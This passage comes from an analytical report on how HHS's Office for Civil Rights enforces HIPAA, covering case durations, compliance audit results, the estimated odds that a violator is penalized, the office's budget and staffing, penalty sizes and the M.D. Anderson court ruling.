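| Regional Women's Health Group | Dec 2020 | Apr 2026 | 64 |
| Assured Imaging | May 2020 | Apr 2026 | 71 |

The median duration is 53 months, about ten fewer than in 2024. The true difference may be larger, since OCR sometimes announces a settlement long after signing it. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* (2026) notes that the agreements with Top of the World Ranch and MMG Fusion both dated from June 2025, about eight months before OCR announced them. If the cases are counted as ending at signing, MMG Fusion's took 29 months and Top of the World Ranch's took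 between 18 and 29.

Those two are the clearest examples of quick settlements in 2025. A third settlement that year, with Deer Oaks Behavioral Health, is harder to classify. It came in July, 21 months after the company disclosed a ransomware attack, but OCR had opened the investigation after an earlier breach and then expanded it (Dissent, 2025, *HHS’ Office for Civil Rights Settles HIPAA Privacy and Security Rule Investigation*).

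Part of the improvement in 2026 reflects the age of the cases. None of that year's nine cases began before 2020, whereas most of the 2024 cases did. OCR may have already finished its oldest cases.

The 2026 settlements also weaken the argument that narrow investigations are faster. HHS lists only a risk analysis failure for Consociate and for Regional Women's Health Group, yet those cases took 53 and 64 months. All four organizations in the April announcement had failed on risk analysis, but HHS's count of completed cases in its risk analysis initiative rose only from 12 to 13. Whether HHS counts a case in the initiative therefore doesn't reliably show whether the case was narrow.

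Two of the organizations also caused delays before OCR became involved. HHS (2026) says OSF Healthcare discovered its ransomware attack in April 2021 but did not report the breach until October. MMG Fusion, a dental software company, never reported its December 2020 incident, and OCR learned of it from a complaint in January 2023, according to Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*. Both settlements were announced 63 months after the incident or its discovery.

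The table leaves out Azul Vision, a California eye care provider that settled a records complaint in August 2026, because the complaint's date is unknown. The HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000* (2026) counts the settlement as the ninth penalty of the year, so the Lehigh Valley settlement in October was at least the tenth.

### Changing the rules

HHS was just as slow to change the Privacy Rule. The amendments of November 2026 shorten the deadline for handing over records and require online lists of fees and free transfers of records to patients' health apps, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

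Many of the proposals grew out of a 2018 request for public comments (HHS, *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*). HHS released its draft in December 2020 and took comments until May 6, 2021 (MedPro, *Changes Are Coming to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*). It then took almost five years to send a final version to the White House budget office, which received it on April 4, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Alder (2026) counts 5 years, 11 months and 6 days from proposal to final rule in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, and organizations have until July to comply. By then, patients will have waited more than six and a half years from the draft for the shorter deadline.

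HHS can move faster. It proposed special protections for reproductive health records in April 2023 and finished that rule a year later, though a court later struck it down. But HHS has delayed the final version of a stronger Security Rule, which it proposed in December 2024, until 2027, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

The longest delay has been in sharing penalty money with the people harmed. In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress told HHS to set up a way to do this. In 2026, 17 years later, OCR had still not proposed a rule for it, according to the HIPAA Journal.

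## How many violations did the regulator never see?

OCR's audits suggest that it missed nearly all violations. In 2016 and 2017, OCR checked the risk analyses of 63 randomly chosen providers, health plans and clearinghouses, and 54 (86 percent) fell short. If failure was still that common in 2024, about 1.5 million organizations were breaking the risk analysis rule that year, and OCR penalized 14 for it.

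### What complaints and breach reports miss

OCR's case counts depend on what patients and organizations notice and choose to report.

A patient knows when a clinic has not sent her file, but not whether it has ever done a risk analysis. OCR's annual report for 2024 lists 660 complaints about improper use or disclosure of information, 541 about access to records, and only 147 about administrative safeguards, the group of security duties that includes risk analysis.

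Breach reports show more about security, but only after something has gone wrong, and only if the organization notices and knows it must report. In 2017 OCR audited 41 contractors, 32 of which said they had never had a breach. OCR's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) adds that many contractors had not understood that the duty to report breaches applied to them.

Small breaches rarely lead to an investigation, even when they are reported. Organizations reported 64,592 breaches in 2022, according to *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. About 64,000 of those breaches affected fewer than 500 people. In 2024 OCR opened only two compliance reviews because of breaches that small. Many small breaches may involve no violation, since a careful office can still mail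 a letter to the wrong address, but OCR seldom finds out whether a violation occurred.

Audits are a better check because OCR picks the organizations itself. It has published results from two rounds, which covered 322 organizations in total.

### The pilot audits of 2011 and 2012

OCR hired the accounting firm KPMG to carry out the first round of audits. It originally planned 150, according to Cooley's *Department of Health and Human Services Commences HIPAA Pilot Audit Program*. KPMG completed 115, covering 61 providers, 47 health plans and seven clearinghouses. OCR left out contractors, which were not yet directly liable under its regulations.

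These audits were thorough. Auditors spent three to five working days at each organization, interviewed managers and tested documents against a protocol covering all three HIPAA rules. OCR deliberately included organizations of very different sizes. Of the 115 organizations audited, 26 had revenues or assets above $1 billion, and 36 had revenues below $50 million.

*HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (Rinker, 2013), which presented the results for OCR, reported that only 13 organizations (11 percent) had no negative findings or observations. Nine of the 13 were health plans, some of which may have had little for KPMG to test. Eight plans said that an insurer provided all their coverage, which left only one privacy procedure to check.

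KPMG tested 59 providers on security and found at least one problem at 58 of them, though that count shows little about how serious the problems were. Forty-seven of the 59 (80 percent) had no complete and accurate risk assessment, which is a more useful result because lacking one is itself a violation. Twenty of the 35 plans tested and two of the seven clearinghouses also lacked one.

Small organizations seemed to do worst. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Audits Results Released* (2012) reported that six of the first 20 organizations audited were small, and that these six accounted for 66 percent of the deficiencies. Six organizations are too few to give a reliable rate, but Rinker also reported that the smallest organizations in the full round of audits struggled with privacy, security and breach notification.

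The auditors recorded a cause for each of their 980 findings and observations. The most common, in 289 cases, was that the organization had not known about the requirement. Most of these involved duties that the rules state explicitly. An organization won't report itself for neglecting a duty it doesn't know about.

Some organizations also tried to look better than they were by producing newly written policies they had not trained their staff on, misrepresenting facts to the auditors, or disavowing what their employees had said. Even on-site audits may therefore have missed some violations.

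None of the 115 audits led to a penalty, according to TeachPrivacy.

### The audits of 2016 and 2017

OCR switched to desk audits for the second round. Organizations had ten business days to upload documents, and nobody visited them. OCR first audited 166 providers, plans and clearinghouses, of which 150 were providers, and then 41 contractors. It randomly assigned 103 of the 166 to questions on privacy and breach notification and the other 63 to questions on security.

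OCR rated each organization from 1 to 5 on each requirement. A 1 or a 2 meant the organization met the requirement fully or substantially. A 3 meant an inadequate attempt, a 4 meant negligible effort, and a 5 meant the organization had given OCR no evidence of a serious attempt to comply.

The table counts ratings of 1 and 2 as meeting the requirement. It leaves out organizations to which a requirement did not apply, such as those without a website, so some percentages differ slightly from OCR's. "Providers and plans" includes the few clearinghouses.

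| Requirement | Group | Number tested | Met it | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell patients about a breach on time | Providers and plans | 96 | 73 (76%) | 12 |
| Post the privacy notice prominently online | Providers and plans | 100 | 75 (75%) | 15 |
| Include the required content in the privacy notice | Providers and plans | 103 | 36 (35%) | 16 |
| Include the required content in breach letters | Providers and plans | 98 | 29 (30%) | 7 |
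| Notify the client of a breach properly | Contractors | 9 | 2 (22%) | 0 |
| Carry out a risk analysis | Contractors | 41 | 7 (17%) | 6 |
| Carry out a risk analysis | Providers and plans | 63 | 9 (14%) | 13 |
| Reduce the risks to a reasonable level | Contractors | 41 | 5 (12%) | 7 |
| Give patients access to their records | Providers and plans | 103 | 11 (11%) | 11 |
| Reduce the risks to a reasonable level | Providers and plans | 63 | 4 (6%) | 16 |

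Most organizations met only the two simplest requirements, which involve a deadline and a link on a website. For risk analysis, some sent OCR irrelevant documents, such as a conflict-of-interest sheet that employees had signed. Others sent a template manual with no sign that anyone had adapted or used it. Many relied on outside companies whose work did not meet the requirement, or assumed buying a security product was enough.

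On patient access, many organizations said that no patient had ever asked for their records, which OCR thought showed a misunderstanding of the rule. Many told patients that the deadline for a response was 60 days, when it was 30. The only organization with a top rating documented five requests and answered them all within 30 days, most within a day.

These results are limited because a desk audit tests paperwork. The 89 percent that failed on access did not show OCR that their procedures were right, but that doesn't mean they refused patients their files. Some failures may also have come from confusion about what to send. Of the 56 organizations that replied to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents.

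The choice of requirements also lowers the scores. OCR selected risk analysis and access partly because the pilot round and its own cases had already pointed to weaknesses there. The results therefore don't represent compliance with HIPAA as a whole.

OCR sorted organizations by type, size, location and other features and drew at random from each group, so the sample's mix does not match the industry's. Hospitals, for example, made up 25 of the 150 providers. OCR also excluded organizations already under investigation, and it later described participation as voluntary. The exclusion and voluntary participation probably both made the industry look more compliant than it was. The contractors came from lists that the audited providers and plans had supplied.

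The sample of 63 organizations is small. If it is treated as a simple random sample, the 86 percent failure rate on risk analysis has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 92 percent. Even at the low end, most organizations fell short. The pilot audits used a different method and also found that most fell short.

### The inspector general's criticism

In November 2024, the inspector general concluded that OCR had met its legal duty to conduct periodic audits but that the audits were too narrow and probably had not improved security. OCR's protocol contains 180 requirements, and the 2016 and 2017 audits tested eight. Only two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule, and both were administrative. OCR tested none of the physical and technical safeguards that keep intruders out of computer systems. It had also planned a smaller set of comprehensive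 on-site audits but never did them.

The follow-up was even weaker. OCR found serious problems at more than 70 organizations and opened compliance reviews of three. It neither required the others to fix anything nor checked whether they had.

OCR accepted three of the inspector general's four recommendations: to test physical and technical safeguards, to set criteria for when an audit should lead to a compliance review, and to measure whether audits improve security. It made the first conditional on funding. OCR said it had fewer than 100 investigators and that a lack of money had limited the size, scope and frequency of its audits.

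OCR rejected the recommendation to adopt standards and guidance for ensuring that audited organizations correct their deficiencies on time. OCR said it can't force an organization to accept a corrective action plan, because the organization may pay a fine instead and OCR has no power to seek a court order. It also said it lacked the money and staff to pursue every deficiency, and that it had designed the audits as voluntary advice, so organizations might refuse to take part if they risked a penalty.

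The inspector general replied that an organization that pays a fine must still comply with the rules. It suggested that OCR at least warn audited organizations that uncorrected problems could lead to a compliance review and a fine.

OCR's argument about its powers is partly right, but it does not explain why OCR opened only three reviews, since it needed no new law to open more. The shortage of staff is a better explanation, since seventy reviews would equal about a tenth of all those OCR opened in 2024. The argument about voluntary participation fits poorly with the HITECH Act, which requires audits "to ensure" that organizations comply.

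The inspector general has since closed the three accepted recommendations as implemented. It closed the rejected one as unimplemented on July 15, 2026.

### A third round without published results

OCR has given conflicting accounts of what happened next. It told Congress that a lack of money had kept it from beginning any audits in 2024, but according to HHS's audit page, last reviewed on December 31 of that year, OCR has "initiated" its 2024-2025 audits. These were to cover 50 organizations and the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR’s Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway* reports that OCR's deputy director, Tim Noonan, also said the round began in December 2024. OCR may have announced the round in December and started the audits in 2025, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

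HHS promised to publish a report once the audits were complete. In July 2026 its audit page still showed the original announcement and no results, so it is unclear how many of the 50 planned audits OCR carried out in 2025 and 2026. The page also describes a 41-question survey asking the organizations audited in 2016 and 2017 whether the audits had changed what they did, but it gives no survey results.

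The stronger Security Rule that HHS has delayed until 2027 would require an annual audit of each organization's compliance, according to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026). The audits might reduce violations, but OCR would see more violations only if it obtained the audit results.

### The chance that a violator is penalized

The audits make it possible to estimate how likely an organization that breaks a rule is to be penalized in a given year, which can't be determined from OCR's case files. Multiplying the number of regulated organizations by the share that failed the audit gives an estimated number of violators, which can then be compared with the number of penalties for the same failure. OCR has estimated that HIPAA covers 822,600 providers, plans and clearinghouses, and 1,000,000 contractors, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity*.

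The answer depends heavily on what counts as a violation, so the table uses two definitions. The broad one includes every organization rated 3, 4 or 5, and the narrow one includes only those rated 5. The access rows leave out contractors, which OCR did not test on that duty. They include 2022 because OCR announced 17 access penalties that year, compared with six completed in 2024.

| Duty and year | Definition | Estimated violators | Penalties | Chance of a penalty |
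|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis, 2024 | Broad | 1,534,000 | 14 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Risk analysis, 2024 | Narrow | 316,000 | 14 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Patient access, 2024 | Broad | 735,000 | 6 | 1 in 122,000 |
| Patient access, 2024 | Narrow | 88,000 | 6 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Patient access, 2022 | Broad | 735,000 | 17 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Patient access, 2022 | Narrow | 88,000 | 17 | 1 in 5,200 |

A violator's yearly chance of being penalized was therefore between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 120,000. Only the penalty counts in this table are measured for the years shown. The numbers of violators are estimates based on the assumptions that the audited organizations resembled the rest of the industry, that compliance had not changed much since 2017, and that OCR's count of organizations is roughly right. The count of contractors is the least certain because it is a round million.

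Even if these assumptions were badly wrong, the chance of a penalty would still be very small. If only one organization in ten lacked an adequate risk analysis in 2024, the chance would have been 1 in 13,000. If OCR's count included no contractors, the chance would have been 1 in 50,000 under the broad definition. Counting several years together does not raise the chance much either. By August 2026, seven years into its campaign on patient access, HHS had announced 55 enforcement actions, or one for roughly every 13,000 providers and plans that would have failed the access audit.

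In 2024, OCR penalized 1 in 60 of the organizations it required to take corrective action. The chance of a penalty was far lower for violators overall, mainly because OCR never investigated most of them. Even if all 1,333 organizations that took corrective action that year had lacked a proper risk analysis and OCR had penalized every one, a violator's chance of a penalty would have been only about 1 in 1,150 under the broad definition.

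These averages combine organizations with very different chances of being investigated. One that reports a large breach can expect an investigation. A small practice with records on fewer than 500 people can't have a large breach, so OCR is very unlikely ever to look at its security unless a patient complains or the press takes an interest.

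## What staff and money did the regulator have?

OCR had 121 investigators in 2003 and about half as many in 2022, although it was receiving far more complaints by then. From 2013 to 2025, Congress gave it between $38.6 million and $39.8 million a year. OCR covered part of its costs with money from HIPAA settlements.

### Fewer investigators, more cases

The table below covers all the laws OCR enforces, because the same investigators work on HIPAA and civil rights cases. It uses federal fiscal years, which begin the previous October. A post is one full-time job for a year.

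HHS gives the investigator counts for 2010 and 2022 in its fiscal 2027 budget summary. Report on Patient Privacy (2022) quotes the counts for 2003 and 2020 from an earlier budget request. Most of the other numbers come from HHS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees* and its editions for other years. Italics mark estimates and plans.

| Fiscal year | Cases received | Investigators | Cases per investigator | Posts paid from appropriation | Appropriation (millions) | Settlement money (millions) |
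|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,948 | 121 | 16 | — | — | — |
| 2010 | *11,500* | 111 | *103* | — | $41.1 | — |
| 2015 | 22,617 | — | — | 167 | $38.8 | — |
| 2017 | *30,200* | — | — | 150 | $38.7 | $8.1 |
| 2020 | 27,182 (HIPAA only) | 77 | at least 353 | — | $38.8 | — |
| 2021 | 45,832 | 71 | 646 | — | $38.7 | — |
| 2022 | 51,788 | 60 | 863 | 129 | $39.8 | $20.7 |
| 2023 | — | — | — | *129* | $39.8 | *$29.8* |
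| 2024 | — | — | — | 101 | $39.8 | $18.0 |
| 2025 | — | — | — | *113* | $39.8 | *$10.0* |

The 2010 estimate is the 2011 total of 12,039 complaints, adjusted down using HHS's statement that cases grew by about 5 percent a year in that period. The 2017 estimate is the 2016 total of 24,523 complaints plus the 23 percent increase that HHS reported. The 2020 row shows HIPAA complaints for the calendar year.

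The ratio for 2003 is too low. HHS's *Fiscal Year 2017 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* lists 2,268 privacy and security complaints for fiscal 2003, more than the 1,948 that HHS later gave for all of OCR's cases, so the two documents must define a case differently. The rise since 2010 is more reliable and still about eightfold. HHS also has two versions of the 2022 numbers. Its 2024 budget request lists 51,778 complaints and about 64 investigators, or 809 complaints per investigator.

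The central intake unit, which OCR set up in 2012, sorts complaints within 15 days, and most never lead to an investigation, so no investigator handles 800 a year. HHS puts the workload at about 298 complaints per investigator in 2022, up from 232 the year before. HHS doesn't explain how it calculated these numbers, but they probably leave out many of the complaints that the intake unit closes.

HIPAA privacy and security complaints fell from 79 percent of OCR's caseload in 2015 to roughly 59 percent in 2022. The number of HIPAA complaints fell by about 3,600 from 2021 to 2022, so the record total in 2022 came from a rise in complaints under the other laws OCR enforces.

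Complaints grew over the long term partly because they became easier to file. HHS attributes much of the jump after 2013 to an online complaint form, so more complaints don't necessarily mean that organizations were breaking the rules more often.

### A flat appropriation

OCR received $41.1 million in 2010, including $3.3 million from federal trust funds. Prices rose about 46 percent between then and October 2024, according to the adjustment HHS applied to HIPAA fines. OCR would have needed about $60 million in 2025 to match its 2010 buying power, and it received a third less than that.

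The regulator's appropriation was $1 million larger in 2024 than in 2015, but it paid for 101 posts, down from 167.

Presidents asked for very different amounts, as the next table shows. The amounts are in millions of dollars, after small transfers to other offices.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $42.7 | $38.7 |
| 2018 | $32.5 | $38.7 |
| 2019 | $30.9 | $38.7 |
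| 2020 | $30.3 | $38.8 |
| 2021 | $30.3 | $38.7 |
| 2022 | $47.9 | $39.8 |
| 2023 | $60.3 | $39.8 |
| 2024 | $78.0 | $39.8 |

The first Trump administration tried to cut the regulator's budget by about a fifth, but Congress refused. The Biden administration then asked for large increases, and Congress approved only an extra $1 million, in 2022. In 2023 the Senate proposed the full amount requested and the House proposed $47.9 million, but the final law left the budget unchanged.

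The 2024 request would have nearly doubled OCR's staff, from 178 posts to 346, including those paid from settlements. The largest item was $17.3 million for 96 investigators and other enforcement staff, or about $180,000 a post. HHS expected them to bring the number of open cases back to normal by 2026.

### Money from settlements

OCR may keep the money it collects in HIPAA cases and spend it on enforcing HIPAA, but not on its civil rights work. In 2022 HHS budgeted $20.7 million of this money, about a third of OCR's total funds, which paid for 49 of OCR's 178 posts.

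This income is hard to predict. Anthem's $16 million settlement in 2018 equaled about 40 percent of that year's appropriation, while all 22 penalties announced in 2022 came to less than 6 percent.

For fiscal 2022 to 2024, HHS budgeted $68.6 million in settlement money, more than four times the $15.7 million in penalties that OCR announced in those calendar years. If OCR spent what HHS budgeted, it was using up savings from earlier cases.

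OCR can save this money because it doesn't expire at the end of the year. OpenOMB's *Office for Civil Rights*, a White House budget schedule, lists $18 million carried over from earlier years and another $19 million in expected collections and reimbursements. OCR announced less than $19 million in penalties every year from 2019 to 2025.

Savings only delay the problem. HHS planned for about $10 million a year from 2025 onward, half what it budgeted in 2022. HIPAA Journal had already concluded that settlement money could no longer make up for the flat appropriation. It also noted that OCR will have less to spend once it has to share penalties with the people harmed, as Congress ordered in 2009.

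An office that keeps its penalties has a reason to pursue organizations that can pay a lot, whether or not they did the most harm, and to prefer a paid settlement to corrective action without a payment. OCR's record shows little sign that it acted on these incentives. In 2019 HHS lowered the yearly caps on most fines, which reduced what OCR could collect. In 2022 OCR spent much of its effort on small cases about patients' access to their records, which brought in very little money.

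Settlement money can also replace an appropriation instead of adding to it, and the evidence for this problem is better. In HHS's *Fiscal Year 2019 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees*, the administration proposed to cut OCR's appropriation by $7.6 million and use $3 million more from settlements. The HIPAA policy division would have dropped from 18 appropriated posts to eight, with settlement money making up the difference. A new division for conscience and religious freedom would have grown from one post to six. The plan would also have cut contract investigators in the regional offices. Congress kept the appropriation flat, so OCR did not have to absorb the full cut.

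### The backlog and the cuts of 2025

OCR's backlog more than tripled in one year, from 6,532 cases at the end of September 2024 to 21,936 at the end of September 2025. It grew by roughly 900 cases a month until May 2025, when it stood at 13,274, and by about 1,900 a month after that.

The backlog grew as OCR lost staff. In spring 2025, HHS cut thousands of jobs across the department and closed five of its ten regional offices, including those in New York and San Francisco. OCR conducts most of its investigations from regional offices. HHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees* attributed this growth to a "recent sharp decrease in the number of investigators on staff".

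A year later HHS gave a different explanation, "over a decade of discretionary budget constraints". Tight budgets do explain why OCR had so few investigators to begin with. But the appropriation in 2025 was exactly the same as the year before, so the loss of staff is a much better explanation for why the backlog tripled that year.

The size of the loss is uncertain. HHS estimated 113 posts for 2025, down 17 percent from 136 in 2024 when settlement-funded posts are included, but it does not say how many of the lost posts were investigators.

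It is also unclear how many of the waiting cases concern HIPAA. HHS calls them a "civil rights case backlog" in its 2027 budget summary, which could mean cases under civil rights laws or all the cases of the Office for Civil Rights. The second meaning is more likely because HHS cites the 51,788 complaints of 2022 in the same paragraph, about 30,000 of which concerned HIPAA.

The backlog's growth also suggests that it includes HIPAA cases. It grew by 15,404 cases in fiscal 2025. OCR received about 12,000 complaints under its other laws in 2021, fewer than the 2025 increase, and about 21,000 in 2022, the record year. Even if it received as many in 2025 as in 2022, it would have had to leave nearly three quarters of them open to produce the increase, whereas in fiscal 2024 it closed almost as many as it received.

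The starting figure of 6,532 cases also fits this reading. The number of open HIPAA complaints rose from about 3,000 to about 5,000 during 2024, so these complaints probably made up about half to three quarters of the cases in September. HHS has not published the split for 2025, so any estimate of HIPAA's share of the 21,936 cases would be a guess.

### More duties and a planned merger

OCR's duties grew while its appropriation stayed flat. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a ban on sex discrimination in health care, which HHS expected to increase OCR's workload by at least 25 percent in 2017. HHS reported that civil rights cases rose by 48 percent that year.

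In 2020 Congress ordered HHS to enforce Part 2, the rules that keep drug and alcohol treatment records confidential. In its 2024 budget request, HHS asked for $5.8 million and 37 new posts to handle complaints and breach reports about these records. Congress did not increase the appropriation. Organizations had to comply with the revised rules by February 16, 2026, and OCR has to enforce them with a smaller staff than it had when HHS made the request.

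HHS also plans to merge OCR into a larger office. It proposed an Assistant Secretary for Enforcement in its 2026 budget and changed the title to Assistant Secretary for Civil Rights and Appeals in its 2027 budget. The new office would also include Medicare's appeals judges, the Departmental Appeals Board, two offices that oversee research and a new office for animal research. For 2027, HHS requested 919 posts for the combined office, 46 more than in 2026, and an extra $6 million outside the Medicare trust funds. It says part of the money would go to reducing the backlog.

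The merger would put OCR and the board that hears appeals against its fines under the same official. HHS promises "firewalls" between enforcement and appeals and says each office will keep its legal powers. An organization that appeals a fine would still have some reason to doubt the board's independence, though it could then appeal to the federal courts.

The merger also makes OCR's staffing harder to track. In its 2027 summary, HHS gives staff numbers only for the combined office, where most employees work on Medicare appeals. If HHS keeps reporting staff this way, outsiders won't be able to see from the budget how many people enforce HIPAA.

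### Did money or priorities limit the penalties?

OCR investigated fewer complaints because it was short of staff. It closed about 3,600 complaint investigations a year around 2010, or 32 per investigator. In 2022 it closed roughly 1,600, or 27 per investigator. These figures are rough because they use averages over several years and because investigators also handled civil rights cases and a growing number of breach reports. But investigations clearly fell along with the number of investigators.

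Penalties rose while the number of investigators fell. OCR had the most investigators in 2003 but penalized nobody until 2008. It announced two penalties in 2010, when it had 111 investigators, and 22 in 2022, when it had about 60. From 2021 to 2022 alone, the number of investigators fell by about a tenth while penalties rose from 14 to 22.

The count of penalties was high in 2022 mainly because OCR had decided in 2019 to pursue providers that withheld patients' records. Some of the increase also came from Congress raising the fines in 2009. Cases take years, so the 2022 penalties partly reflect the staff of earlier years, but OCR had only 77 investigators in 2020, still far fewer than in 2010.

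Money may have influenced that decision, because an office with few investigators has good reason to choose cases that are simple to prove.

During the same period, the share of investigated privacy complaints that OCR resolved within a year rose from 70 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2022. This may be partly because OCR investigated a smaller share of complaints.

The slowdown in penalties after August 2025 is harder to explain, because OCR's staff and priorities both changed that year. HHS lists a civil rights review of Maine's education department over transgender athletes in women's sports among its 2025 accomplishments. OCR began the review in February, found violations in March and referred the matter to the Department of Justice. The review shows that OCR can finish a case within weeks when its leaders want a quick result, though this one needed much less investigation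 than a data breach because the main facts were public.

By a rough calculation, if Congress had funded the 96 enforcement posts in the 2024 request, the new staff would have added about 19 penalties a year to the existing 22. This assumes that all 96 posts went to investigators who each closed 30 complaint investigations a year, for a total of 2,880, and that about one in 152 ended in a penalty, as in 2024.

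OCR could also have reached 41 penalties by penalizing 3.1 percent, instead of 1.7 percent, of the organizations that had to take corrective action in 2024. This would have required no new investigations, but it would still have taken extra work, because OCR needs stronger evidence and more of its lawyers' time to impose a fine than to accept a promise to improve.

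## How large were the penalties, and what did they add up to?

The median penalty in 2024 was $213,908, and the 22 penalties totaled $9,944,612. Most investigations of breach reports ended without a penalty, so the average across all those OCR closed was about $10,000. For an organization that had skipped its risk analysis but not yet had a breach, the expected penalty was about $6 a year.

### From $10,000 to $3 million

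Northeast Surgical Group in Michigan paid the smallest amount, $10,000, after a ransomware attack on the records of 15,298 patients. Solara Medical Supplies, a California company that serves people with diabetes, paid the largest, $3 million. The figures in the table are calculated from the amounts HHS lists for each case.

| Size of penalty | Number | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
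| Under $100,000 | 7 | $435,581 | 4% |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | 6 | $983,016 | 10% |
| $250,000 to $999,999 | 6 | $2,836,015 | 29% |
| $1 million or more | 3 | $5,690,000 | 57% |

Solara, Warby Parker and Gulf Coast Pain Management paid more than the other 19 organizations combined. Their payments raise the average to $452,028, more than twice the median.

*HHS Office for Civil Rights Settles Ransomware Cybersecurity Investigation for $250,000* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the press release confirming that Cascade Eye and Skin Centers paid $250,000. The figure of $2,500,000 is a misprint, and using it would not change the median.

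Organizations with several failures paid the highest median penalty, about $524,000. The median was $100,000 in the six cases about access to records and $90,000 in the five cases where a poor or missing risk analysis was the only failure.

The size of a penalty had little to do with the number of people affected. Inmediata paid about 16 cents for each person whose data it exposed, Solara paid $26, and USR Holdings, a Florida contractor whose breach affected 2,903 people, paid $116. Inmediata had already settled with 33 states, which may explain some of the difference. The law also sets fines for each requirement violated and each day the violation lasts, so a breach of a million records doesn't automatically cost more than a breach of a thousand. HHS does not explain how it set each amount.

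The average announced penalty fell from $2.6 million in 2018, or $1.1 million without Anthem's record $16 million penalty, to about $100,000 in 2022, then rose to roughly $400,000 in 2025. The 152 penalties that HHS had counted by October 2024 averaged about $953,000. Since 2003, OCR has announced at least $158 million in penalties, about as much as Congress gives it in four years.

### Discounts and lower caps

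OCR settles for less than the fine it could impose, but HHS doesn't publish the size of the discount. We can't estimate it from the 2024 amounts either, because the cases that settled are too different from those that ended in fines. The median settlement, $227,816, was slightly higher than the median fine, $200,000, but five of the nine fines were each for withholding one patient's records. OCR also discounts fines, as it did for Gums Dental.

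The lower yearly caps that HHS adopted in 2019 reduced the maximum fine OCR could threaten in most cases. For an organization that broke three requirements for four years and should have known better, but was not willfully neglectful, the maximum fell from $18 million to $1.2 million before adjusting for inflation. The cap for uncorrected willful neglect stayed the same, so OCR now gains much more by proving willful neglect, which takes more evidence.

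The average penalty fell every year from 2019 to 2022, as one would expect after such a change. But OCR also began its campaign on patient access in 2019, and the penalties in those cases are small. The published figures don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

Congress added another reason for leniency in January 2021, when it amended the HITECH Act. HHS must now consider whether an organization had followed "recognized security practices", such as federal cybersecurity guidelines, for at least the previous 12 months. If so, OCR can reduce the fine or end an audit early. It can't fine an organization more for lacking such practices. HHS mentions no such reduction in its summaries of the 22 cases from 2024. Organizations with good security programs have probably done a risk analysis, so OCR would seldom penalize them.

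OCR has been pressing Congress for larger fines, and a court ruling in 2021 made it harder for HHS to raise them on its own.

### The M.D. Anderson ruling

In 2012 a thief took a laptop from a faculty member at the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, and a trainee lost a USB drive. A visiting researcher lost another drive in 2013. None of the three devices was encrypted, and together they held data on nearly 35,000 people. The center reported the losses, and OCR fined it $4,348,000 in 2017.

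An administrative law judge and the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the fine. M.D. Anderson then became the first organization to challenge a HIPAA fine in a federal appeals court, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. After it appealed, HHS conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the whole fine in January 2021. The three judges gave four independent reasons in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (Oldham, 2021).

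The first concerned encryption. HHS's regulation required the center to implement "a mechanism" to encrypt patient data, and the center had one. It told employees to encrypt portable devices, gave them a tool for doing so and trained them to use it. Three unencrypted devices showed that some employees had ignored the mechanism or that the center had enforced it loosely, not that the center had no mechanism. Oldham wrote that HHS could propose a stricter rule.

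The court also rejected HHS's view that losing data is the same as disclosing it. HHS defines disclosure as releasing, transferring, giving access to or divulging information outside the organization. The court read each of these as an act by the organization, and the victim of a theft has done none of them. It also read the definition to require that someone outside receive the information, and HHS conceded that it could not prove anyone had. HHS objected that this reading would make the rule hard to enforce. Oldham replied that HHS could make that argument when it revised its regulations.

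The court then considered whether HHS had treated similar cases consistently. An employee of the Cedars-Sinai hospital system had lost an unencrypted laptop in a burglary. It held data on more than 33,000 patients, but HHS had imposed no penalty. The administrative law judge had refused to compare the two cases. The court held that an agency must treat similar cases alike or explain why it does not, because otherwise it could "give free passes to its friends and hammer its enemies".

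Finally, the fine was above the legal limit. The administrative law judge had found reasonable cause, not willful neglect. Congress had capped fines for reasonable cause at $100,000 a year for each requirement, but HHS had applied a cap of $1.5 million. The center's violations covered three calendar years for encryption and two for disclosure, so the fine could have been at most $500,000. HHS's own regulations also told it to consider whether the losses had caused physical, financial or reputational harm or had kept anyone from getting care, and HHS could not show that they had.

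The ruling on consistency could cause OCR the most trouble. OCR penalizes about one in 60 of the organizations from which it obtains corrective action, so almost any organization it fines can find a similar one that paid nothing. OCR can explain how the cases differ, but that takes more work from its investigators and lawyers.

The ruling on disclosure makes stolen data a weaker basis for a fine, at least when OCR can't show who received it. OCR can avoid this problem by penalizing the security failure instead, as it did in most of the 2024 cases.

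The court held that Congress had set the lower caps, so in the Fifth Circuit only Congress can raise them. HHS had presented the caps as its own choice, which suggests that a later administration could otherwise have withdrawn them.

The decision is binding in only three states, and judging by HHS's descriptions, none of the organizations penalized in 2024 was based in them. About a ninth of Americans live in those states, so two or three cases there would have been typical, but having none could easily be chance.

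### Can OCR impose a fine without a jury?

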